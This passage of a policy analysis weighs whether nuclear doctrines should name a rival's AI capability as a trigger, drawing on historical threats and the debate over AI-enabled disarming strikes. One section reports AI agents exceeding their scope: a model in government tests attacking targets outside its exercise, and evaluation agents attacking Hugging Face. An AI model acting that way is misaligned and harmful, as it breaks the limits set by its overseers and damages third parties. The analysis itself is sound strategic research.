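- an attack on the state leadership or the nuclear command;
- an attack on strategic installations;
- a wartime need to stop the war from expanding or to seize the initiative;
- a threat to the country's existence and its people's lives.

North Korea's law allows it to use nuclear weapons if a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is "judged" to be coming, according to the translation quoted in the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The condition for attacks on the leadership covers a "nuclear or non-nuclear attack", DW reported. Both conditions are formally tied to an act, but Pyongyang alone decides whether that act is about to happen.

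A rival's capability can influence that judgement. Suppose South Korea and the United States deployed an AI system that could track North Korea's mobile missile launchers. Owning the system would not meet any of the five conditions, but in a crisis North Korean leaders might treat it as evidence that a disarming strike was near. A law that allows nuclear use when an attack is judged imminent can therefore raise the risk of nuclear use over a rival's AI, even if it doesn't mention AI.

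Another clause covers attacks that endanger the command system over the nuclear forces. In that case, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", according to the translation in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*. A person might still make the decision. The nuclear analyst Ankit Panda suggested that a senior official might have authority to order the strike if Kim Jong Un were killed. The clause addresses much the same fear as an AI clause would, and it would apply to a cyberattack as well as a missile strike. But it takes effect only after an attack has endangered the command system.

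### Pakistan's four thresholds

Pakistan has published no comparable list. The best-known account of its thresholds came from Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who then ran the Strategic Plans Division, the body that manages the country's arsenal. Two Italian physicists interviewed him and published his remarks in early 2002. Kidwai told them that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons if deterrence failed and India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its land or air forces, strangled its economy, or caused political destabilisation or large-scale internal subversion.

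All four thresholds are effect triggers. India would have to cause serious harm to cross any of them, though it could cross the economic and political ones without a battle. None would cover an Indian system that could merely find Pakistan's missiles. Kidwai's version is one official's account, and he did not say how much territory or how many forces Pakistan would have to lose.

### China's pledge and non-nuclear attacks

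China's no-first-use pledge dates from its first nuclear test, in 1964. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found the pledge in both white papers that Beijing published on security and arms control in 2025.

China would find the pledge hardest to keep after a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces. If conventional missiles or cyberattacks disabled much of its arsenal, the pledge, read literally, would forbid a nuclear response even as China was losing the means to make one. In 2005 Major General Zhu Chenghu told foreign reporters that, in his personal view, China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States fired missiles and precision-guided munitions at targets on Chinese territory. In its recent annual reports on the Chinese military, the Pentagon judges that Chinese strategy probably includes considering a nuclear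 response to a non-nuclear attack on the nuclear forces or their command, though the public pledge contains no such exception.

A written exception would warn an attacker, but it would also make the pledge depend on how Beijing interpreted an attack in progress. Conventional and nuclear missiles can share bases and command systems, so China might mistake a strike on the conventional ones for the start of a disarming attack. Other states would therefore have less reason to trust the pledge.

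Beijing has so far responded to the danger by changing its forces. Its November 2025 white paper describes better early warning, command and control, rapid response and survivability. A 2018 Tsinghua University report, which Saalman summarises, applies similar reasoning to AI. It concludes that instability caused by AI is "not completely unsolvable" and gives the example of strengthening missile silos so that enough weapons survive a first strike.

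### Kennedy's warnings about missiles in Cuba

The clearest public threat over a rival's capability came in September 1962. On 4 September President John F. Kennedy said there was no evidence of offensive ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba, but "the gravest issues would arise" if this changed. On 13 September he said that if Cuba became a significant offensive base for the Soviet Union, the United States would do "whatever must be done" to protect itself. Deploying the missiles would cross this threshold, even if nobody fired them. Kennedy did not specify what kind of force he would use.

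An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. The warnings had failed to prevent the deployment and probably came too late to do so. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had decided on it in the spring, and the first missiles reached Cuba in September. Kennedy now had to make him remove them. Strategists use the word compellence for using a threat to make an opponent stop or undo something. On 16 October, in a meeting he secretly recorded, Kennedy told his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that the United States didn't care. Since he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would now increase the risk.

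Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October. In the same speech he threatened "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union", but only if someone launched a nuclear missile from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere. He thus responded to the capability with a blockade and explicitly threatened nuclear retaliation only if it was used. American nuclear forces were on high alert, however, so both sides knew that a clash at sea could escalate. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

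### The Begin doctrine

Israel announced its policy after using force. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, with conventional bombs. The government declared the next day that it would on no account let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction against the people of Israel. Prime Minister Menachem Begin called the raid a precedent for later governments, and the policy became known as the Begin doctrine. The declaration referred to "all the means at our disposal" and did not specify the kind of force, but Israel has only applied the policy with conventional weapons.

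A reactor is easy to find, and Israel also knew roughly when Iraq's would start operating. The Israeli government said it bombed the reactor before then because a later strike could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The UN Security Council condemned the raid. Iraq later built a larger, secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War.

Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007 without any public warning and admitted the attack only in 2018. In June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States joined in with conventional bombs and missiles. The American version of the rule appears in the 2022 review, which states that Iran "will not be allowed to obtain a nuclear weapon" and traces that policy through successive administrations. The review thus set a capability threshold in a nuclear policy document but attached no nuclear threat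 to it. The same paragraph describes American reliance on "non-nuclear overmatch" to deter Iranian aggression in the region.

### Missile defence, from Reagan to Makarov

Missile defence raised a fear closer to the one behind an AI clause, that a state with good defences might strike first, destroy most of its opponent's missiles and intercept the rest. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the research on such defences that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Within days the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called it an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union in the face of the American nuclear threat.

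Soviet officials threatened to overcome the planned defences with countermeasures and tried to restrict SDI by agreement, but they did not threaten to attack the programme. The Soviet Union had promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and SDI was mostly research, spread over many laboratories and companies. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States kept SDI in the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. The United States never deployed the planned system, and the Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

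Russia went further over NATO's plan for missile defences in Europe. At a Moscow conference on 3 May 2012, General Nikolai Makarov, chief of the General Staff, said that Russia would decide on the pre-emptive use of its available strike weapons if the situation worsened. The main targets would have been planned sites in Romania and Poland, which the United States intended to open in 2015 and 2018. Washington had announced the locations, and construction would be visible by satellite. Makarov mentioned Iskander missiles in Kaliningrad, Russia's territory on the Baltic Sea, as one way to disable the sites. The Iskander can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and Makarov did not specify which.

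Russia never carried out the threat. The Romanian site became operational in 2016 and the Polish base opened in 2024. In 2013 the Pentagon cancelled the last phase of the plan, the part that worried Moscow most, but American officials attributed this to funding problems and the need for more defences against North Korea. Russia did deploy Iskanders in Kaliningrad. Its later deterrence doctrine lists missile defences only as a danger.

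Other Russian officials mentioned nuclear weapons more directly. In August 2008 General Anatoly Nogovitsyn, the deputy chief of the General Staff, said that Poland was exposing itself to a strike by agreeing to host American interceptors. He added that Russian doctrine allowed nuclear use against the allies of nuclear states in some circumstances. In March 2015 the Russian ambassador to Denmark, Mikhail Vanin, told a Danish newspaper that Danish warships would become targets for Russian nuclear missiles if Denmark joined the missile shield. Neither man said that installing the equipment would be enough to bring a nuclear attack, and Russia can aim missiles at a ship for years without firing them.

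### What the capability threats had in common

| Threat | Physical object | Place | Date | Force threatened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Offensive missiles | Cuba | None | Not specified |
| Osirak, 1981 | A reactor | Near Baghdad | Start-up expected that year | "All the means"; conventional in practice |
| SDI, from 1983 | No weapon yet built | Many laboratories | None | None |
| European missile defence, 2012 | Radars and interceptors | Romania and Poland | 2015 and 2018 | Pre-emptive strikes, warhead not specified |

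Governments publicly linked force to a capability in three of these four cases, but they never explicitly threatened nuclear use over the capability alone. The nuclear hints came from individual officials, such as Nogovitsyn and Vanin, and from Medvedev in his later argument about nuclear weapons in Ukraine. These are prominent cases, and a full search of speeches and archives would probably find more. Still, a nuclear clause triggered by a rival's AI alone would have no known precedent in published doctrine.

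The threats of force all concerned a physical object in a known place. Two also had an expected date, though Kennedy made his threat without one. An AI-enabled network for tracking submarines might include sensors or satellites that a state could identify, whereas AGI could exist as software in several data centres. SDI is the closest parallel to AI research, and the only case in which the worried state did not threaten force.

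Whether the owner of the capability had nuclear weapons also mattered. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which could respond with nuclear weapons. When the capability belonged to a nuclear-armed rival, the United States chose a blockade and a deal, and Russia allowed the missile defence sites to open. An AI clause would most likely be aimed at a nuclear-armed rival.

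Cuba is the only one of these cases in which such a rival removed the capability under threat. Kennedy had far stronger naval and air forces around the island, and he offered concessions in return. A state falling behind in AI could not count on a similar local advantage, because the systems it feared would probably be on its rival's territory.

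## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear state

Nobody has shown publicly that a state could use today's AI to destroy a major rival's nuclear forces and escape retaliation, so the argument for an AI clause is mostly about the next ten or twenty years. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), by Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that a country with a large lead in AI could make such a strike a realistic possibility. It draws on *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), in which the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in the journal International Security that better accuracy and sensors were already making arsenals vulnerable.

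Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, expect nuclear states to keep the ability to retaliate after a first strike, even as AI advances. They made this case in Foreign Affairs in 2025 and expanded on it in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

The two sides largely agree on what a disarming strike requires. The attacker must find the mobile launchers and submarines, destroy them and the missile silos before they can fire, disrupt warnings and orders, and intercept whatever survives. The attacker gets one attempt, and the defender will try to stop it at every step.

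Pimpale's argument is mainly about cost. He thinks these tasks are physically possible but have always been too expensive at the necessary scale. By the mid-2030s, he argues, AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by automating most of the design, testing and paperwork. He cites the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending, and sales and administration another 21% or 22%. But even if AI did all that work for free, the remaining 31% to 51% would limit the fall in total costs to a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall also requires much cheaper production, which Pimpale expects because engineering and testing account for much of the price of many components.

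### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. Crews hide the trucks under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and can move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. Lieber and Press acknowledge that the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles during the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that radar satellites, drones and ground sensors have since made hiding harder, but still call finding mobile forces a major challenge.

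AI could help most with analysing intelligence. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. States could also train software to recognise the launchers, using the many pictures they already have, some from military parades. Michael Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that drones could watch launchers persistently while algorithms combined the data almost in real time.

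The sooner an attacker strikes after locating a mobile missile launcher, the smaller the area it has to cover. A launcher that can travel at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. After ten minutes the area is about 310 square kilometres, or one-ninth as large. Roads and terrain would shrink both figures. Unclassified models generally assume that the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads, so better tracking reduces the number needed for each launcher.

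However, AI cannot remove the attacking missile's flight time. Even if the attacker knows exactly where a truck is when it launches the missile, the truck can move before the warhead arrives, and the warhead may miss unless the attacker can update the target in flight.

The defender also has cheap countermeasures. It can cover roads with netting, build decoys, transmit less and drive its launchers faster. If it built nine convincing decoys for every launcher, the attacker would have to hit ten times as many targets or reliably tell the decoys from the launchers. In a crisis, the defender could attack the satellites. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also suggest that it could use its own AI to feed false information into the channels that American intelligence monitors. Most of the other measures do not require advanced AI.

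### Tracking submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another underwater.

An attacker could use AI to find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar satellites, supplemented by satellites that scan the water with lasers. He writes that certain lasers can detect even stationary submarines down to 200 metres, but only in clear weather. He concedes that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily. To track them continuously, the attacker would need underwater drones that are much more autonomous than today's.

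Those drones face limits that better software would only partly relieve. Most have low endurance and cannot communicate covertly over long distances, and covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them. AI can pick a weak signal out of noise, but only if the signal reaches a sensor. The defender can add to the noise or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China can also keep their submarines in defended waters near home, where an attacker would struggle to maintain a network of sensors.

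Both sides of the debate cite the US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines during the Cold War. Lieber and Press write that the United States at times trailed every Soviet ballistic-missile submarine on patrol, and they take this as evidence that no hiding place is permanently safe. Winter-Levy accepts that the US Navy had an advantage between roughly the 1960s and the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were noisier and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But he argues that this never gave the United States the ability to disarm the Soviet Union, which also had missiles on land. Still, the episode suggests that one part of a state's arsenal can remain vulnerable for years before the state adapts.

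Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent, and the United States keeps a much larger share of its warheads on them than Russia or China does. A breakthrough in submarine tracking would therefore threaten the Western powers more than it would threaten Russia, although Russia is more likely to write an AI clause.

### Striking in time

Silos have known locations, and the inaccuracy of incoming missiles used to protect them. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Better navigation and guidance produced this improvement before the recent advances in AI. If their estimate is right, missiles in silos now depend heavily on being launched before an attack arrives.

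Most land-based missiles take just under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale points out that a submarine could fire on a flatter path and cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, but silos deep inside Russia or China may be out of reach at that range. The attacker would also have to coordinate hundreds of strikes, since the first explosions would alert any forces it had not yet hit. AI could improve the planning but do little to overcome the distances.

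A defender can respond by preparing to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads explode. The Pentagon believes China is working towards this ability. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's latest annual report on the Chinese military describes a December 2024 test in which China launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession.

Launch on warning makes a disarming strike harder but also makes false alarms more dangerous. In November 1979, a training tape loaded into an operational American warning computer produced signs of an attack. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an AI system that used only the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic exercise reproduces exactly the data expected in an attack.

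### Disabling warning and NC3

An attacker that could delay the defender's warnings or orders would have more time for the rest of its attack. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command centres and communications links. AI might help an attacker locate mobile command posts or attack warning satellites. It would help much less against a bunker 700 metres underground, which the attacker may already be able to find but probably cannot destroy.

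Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way AI could damage NC3, and the hardest to assess. The weapons themselves are not networked, as Goldstein and Salib point out, so an attacker would have to attack the systems that support them. States are replacing some analogue equipment with digital systems, which could create new weaknesses. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack launch-on-warning systems outright, but he argues that an attacker with AI might confuse or delay them, or make commanders doubt what they see.

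Cutting off the national leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which the commanders open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. According to Horowitz's summary, most accounts suggest that if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and launch rockets to broadcast the order. Specialists disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. An attacker would face the same uncertainty and would have to defeat the backup systems as well as the main ones.

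### Intercepting what survives

To stop the surviving missiles, the attacker's defences would have to track warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound and distinguish them from decoys that are much cheaper to make. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States considered this idea in the 1980s, dropped it because of the cost, and is now pursuing space-based interceptors again under its Golden Dome programme.

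Pimpale explains the economics with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, which strongly favours the side building missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the lagging rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would have the advantage. That would take a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one for military hardware. With a tenfold reduction, the two sides would break even only if each interceptor stopped a missile and the rival used no decoys.

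Estimates for actual missile defense proposals are less encouraging for the attacker. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but certainly not Russia's. Even at a tenth of that price, it would cost $350 billion and leave the United States open to a Russian attack.

AI might help missile defences separate warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data on how Russian or Chinese decoys behave. Russia and China can hide that data or stage misleading tests. They could also bypass the defences. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would approach its target underwater.

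### The survival arithmetic

A method that is nearly perfect against each launcher can still fail to destroy the whole force. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, five survive. If destroying one launcher does not affect the chances of destroying another, the probability of destroying all 100 is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
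|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

If a new AI system could find 99% of a rival's launchers, the attacker would still face at least one surviving launcher in about 63% of cases, and two or more in about 26%. The attacker would therefore be more likely than not to suffer retaliation.

The calculation also depends on how many warheads each launcher carries. Winter-Levy estimates that a single submarine can carry as many as 200. If five submarines are at sea and each has a 95% chance of being sunk, the chance that at least one escapes is about 23%.

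An attacker can improve its odds by using more than one warhead per target. If each warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a silo, the figure from Lieber and Press, then firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave 20 intact on average. Two per silo would leave 2, and three would leave 0.2, with about an 82% chance of destroying them all. This method suits silos because they do not move. If the attacker has the wrong location for a mobile launcher, a second warhead aimed at the same place will probably miss too.

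All of these figures assume independence, and a shared NC3 failure would break that assumption. Launchers hidden hundreds of kilometres apart may still depend on the same warning system or the same orders. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attack on NC3 stops every surviving launcher from firing, and that otherwise the 95% example applies. The average number of launchers able to retaliate falls only from 5 to 4.5, but the chance of no retaliation rises from 0.6% to about 10.5%, because a successful attack on NC3 can prevent retaliation without the attacker having to succeed against all 100 launchers separately. A government that counted only its surviving launchers would badly underestimate the risk of being unable to retaliate.

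Shared failures can also hurt the attacker. A tracking system might work perfectly 99% of the time but fail completely the other 1%, perhaps because the defender has found a disguise that fools it everywhere. On average one launcher would still survive, as in the 99% row of the table. But the attacker would destroy all 100 launchers in 99% of cases, and in the other 1% all 100 would survive and could fire. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists the degree to which AI becomes a single point of failure among the main factors that determine nuclear risk. An attacker that relied on one AI system to find every target would have a single point of failure in its own plan.

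Backup communications and independent launch procedures are very valuable to a defender. Expanding from 100 launchers to 120 would add little security if they all depended on the same vulnerable link.

### What the AI cyber tests show

AI systems have become much better at attacking computer networks. In February 2026 OpenAI, as a precaution, treated a new model as "High" in cyber capability for the first time. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it placed GPT-6 Astra at the higher "Critical" level, which none of its earlier models had reached.

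The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated networks. On 28 September it reported results for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

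AI agents have also broken into a real company. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The attack provides better evidence than a simulation does that these skills work outside the laboratory, but Hugging Face is a public internet company, and its systems differ greatly from a nuclear command network.

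These results do not show that an attacker could breach NC3, let alone disable it. The people who build a test range know what is in it and can reset it and run the test again. A state planning an attack on a rival's NC3 would have to model secret systems from incomplete intelligence. Winter-Levy points out that the attacker could not safely rehearse on the real networks, because the defender might mistake a rehearsal for the start of a first strike. Keeping long-term access to those networks would carry a similar risk.

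A disarming attack would also have to be more reliable than a criminal one. A model that completes an attack in 29.2% of runs is alarming to a company because a criminal can keep trying, but a state trying to prevent nuclear retaliation would need near certainty on its first attempt. It would have to disable many separate systems, which may run different software or none at all, at the right moment and keep them disabled long enough for the rest of the strike to succeed.

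The tests do not show that NC3 is safe, either. Outsiders cannot inspect it, and the recent pace of AI progress makes older assurances less reliable. Governments have also begun to combine cyber operations with military force. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that Washington has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 attack on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026, though neither country had nuclear weapons.

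### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how quickly new threats would emerge. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect states to notice them and respond, as they have since the 1940s. They make an exception for a sudden leap in capability, which might follow if AI systems took over AI research. A lagging state might then be vulnerable for a time. Winter-Levy thinks the danger would be greatest if the leader merely became better at interpreting intelligence it already collected, since a rival might not notice the change. New satellites and interceptors would take years to build and would be easier to see. Most of Pimpale's megaprojects are of this kind, so they would give a rival time to respond.

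The two sides also disagree about who would win a long contest of measures and countermeasures. Pimpale argues that a lagging state could build more silos and submarines, but each one might cost it more than the leader would pay to defeat it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that many countermeasures are cheap and simple. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further, arguing that AI may favour deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises his view that AI could become a "fog of war machine", making it harder for an attacker to be sure of what it sees.

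The value of a disarming strike also depends on how much retaliation the attacker would accept. Many academic specialists hold that destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the attacker. Supporters of damage limitation see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. AI could make damage limitation more effective long before it made a perfect strike possible. A state that is behind in AI might therefore feel threatened by systems that could never fully disarm it.

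Leaders would also have to be willing to order a strike. Pimpale argues that accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the taboo against nuclear use. But this holds only if the strike works and no large retaliation follows. Lalwani asks whether a president told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it without question. The president could not test the claim in advance, and if it were wrong, the country could suffer a nuclear attack in return.

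On present evidence, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument about large arsenals, because an attacker must solve several hard problems at once and fails if any one of them remains unsolved. Pimpale shows how an attacker might make progress on each problem, but his case depends on very large cost reductions that he infers from the spending of two companies. Lieber and Press expect the most powerful states to keep survivable forces while weaker ones struggle to do so. A country with a few dozen launchers and one main command link could have reason to worry much sooner than one with a large arsenal. A sudden leap in AI would make these judgements less reliable.

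For now, a clause about AI-enabled counterforce would describe a possible future danger to Russia, because no known system poses it yet. The fear could still do harm before such a system exists. Both sides of the debate expect a state that doubts its second-strike capability to build more weapons and shorten the time it allows for decisions.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by its director, Daryl Kimball, describes dangers that do not depend on a disarming strike. Kimball warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave commanders less time to think and may give them an AI-generated list of options that omits better ones. Under stress, they may trust the machine over their own judgement. He also warns that autonomous weapons could attack sites connected with nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. Some of these dangers come from a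 state's own AI, so threatening a rival over its AI would not reduce them.

### Kashin's argument about conventional war

A nuclear state could also fear that an AI-equipped rival would defeat its army without attacking its nuclear arsenal. The Russian military analyst Vasily Kashin argues that AI is making nuclear use in such a war more attractive. He made the argument in *ИИ и новая ядерная эпоха* ("AI and the new nuclear age"), an article published in the newspaper Kommersant on 11 October 2026.

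Kashin thinks that during the Cold War, battlefield nuclear weapons offered limited benefits and had enormous drawbacks. With luck, a nuclear artillery shell might destroy one company's defensive position, but an explosion on or near the ground would also cause severe environmental damage. A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area, but at that time it would have disrupted communications only temporarily, because the main types of military equipment were protected against it.

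Modern armies rely on drones built from commercial parts and send huge amounts of data through civilian networks. Kashin argues that they cannot give up this technology, for technical and economic reasons, so a high-altitude explosion could paralyse an army across hundreds of kilometres, and one or a few such weapons might decide a campaign. He expects little direct destruction on the ground but accepts that the loss of electricity and communications would have serious consequences.

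In this argument, the rival is vulnerable because it depends on AI and ordinary electronics, whether or not it is ahead in AI. The state using the weapon might depend on the same technology. Kashin offers no test results to show how many modern drones would fail, and an army that took the threat seriously could protect its most important equipment or keep simpler systems in reserve. He describes the world's reaction to a broken nuclear taboo as the only remaining restraint, but the opponent's own nuclear weapons would also matter a great deal in a war between Russia and NATO.

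Kashin does not expect immediate nuclear use. He writes that a nuclear power would first have to see a danger to its fundamental interests that it could not remove by ordinary means, and that this has not yet happened. His condition depends on how badly a war is going, which makes it an effect trigger. Russia could act on his reasoning under its existing condition for conventional aggression, without adding a reference to AI.

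## Choosing a trigger that both sides can recognise

A government that fears a disarming strike still has to decide which event to name in its doctrine. The rival must be able to recognise and avoid the event, and the declaring state must be able to detect it. Most AI-related events that a clause could name fail at least one of these tests.

The closest existing debate is about sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that seeks dominance through AI. Critics objected that neither side could reliably tell when the other had crossed the threshold for sabotage. The objection is more serious for a nuclear clause, because a state that sabotaged the wrong data centre could pay for the damage but could not compensate for a mistaken nuclear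 strike.

### Four tests and five clauses

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the red line. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing it, the deterring state can monitor it, and that state can communicate it clearly. A nuclear clause should also leave the rival a way to comply and give outsiders some means of checking an accusation. That suggests four tests:

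- The rival knows what the clause forbids.
- The declaring state can tell when the rival has done it.
- A third party, such as a neutral government or an international inspectorate, could check the claim.
- The rival can stop short of the line and know that it has.

A clause could pass all four tests and still be useless if the rival could build the dangerous system without triggering it, so MIRI's condition about bypassing needs a separate check. The missiles in Cuba and the European missile defence sites passed most of these tests because aircraft or satellites could photograph them.

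No state is known to have proposed any of the five illustrative clauses below. Each completes the sentence "The state may consider using nuclear weapons if an adversary ..."

- **AI capability:** "... develops AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work."
- **Computing power:** "... trains an AI model with more than 10^27 operations."
- **Counterforce system:** "... deploys an AI-enabled system able to find and destroy most of the state's nuclear forces."
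- **Attack on NC3:** "... attacks, by any means, the systems that warn or command the state's nuclear forces."
- **Lost retaliation:** "... deprives the state of its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons."

### Why a level of AI capability is the hardest to use

If a state had published the capability clause in 2025, governments could already be arguing about whether the United States had triggered it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 that people would one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, said that a near-perfect score on it was not proof of AGI.

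Drafters who name a test score to avoid the argument would also have to specify the software used in the test. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an AI system learns new skills in unfamiliar puzzles. On the day of its launch, OpenAI's Astra model scored 62.7% with the neutral software that ARC Prize uses to compare models and 99.9% with a more specialised set-up. Both results are genuine, so Astra would cross a 90% threshold with one set-up but not the other. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure and claims that the model "saturates" the test. AI companies have commercial reasons to advertise the same abilities that such a clause would make grounds for nuclear use.

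Newer models have the same problem. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, and the blogger Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that a rival model, Fable 5.2, led one independent index at maximum effort, but that the top models tied at 62 when Fable ran at a lower setting. The ranking also depends on the subject tested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts the original Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the research group Epoch AI's overall index, but behind it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

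METR uses a more intuitive measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR said its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a press report that puts the new horizon at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

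Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He points to OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks its models completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. A declaring state and its rival could therefore cite published evidence for opposite conclusions about whether the rival was close to the line.

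These measures also rise gradually. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute contrasts this with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, which American and British aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior American officials at first refused to believe that their monopoly had ended. The article predicts that there will be no equivalent of those filters for the first superintelligence, and suggests that people may take some time to realise what they have built.

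The important advance may also happen inside a company that has not announced it. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR investigation at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear once METR included unreleased models. A rival's intelligence service would not have the company's cooperation, as METR did, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public report.

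Even a rival that wanted to obey the capability clause would struggle to. MIRI points out that developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be, even at a narrow task such as finding software vulnerabilities. Capabilities can also grow after training, when developers refine the model or give it better tools. A government could approve a model that seemed safely below the threshold and learn months later that it was above it.

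A rival that crossed the threshold would have difficulty proving that it had given up the capability. The Soviet Union could ship its missiles home from Cuba, but a government that deleted a model could not show that no copies remained. Copies may also spread beyond its control. Many Chinese companies, and some American ones, publish models that anyone can download, so a capability built in one country can soon exist in others, including the one that made the threat.

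Private companies do most AI development, and their governments may not know what each laboratory has achieved. A better programming assistant is also a better tool for AI research, and probably for attacking networks, so a rival state cannot tell from the product what it is meant for.

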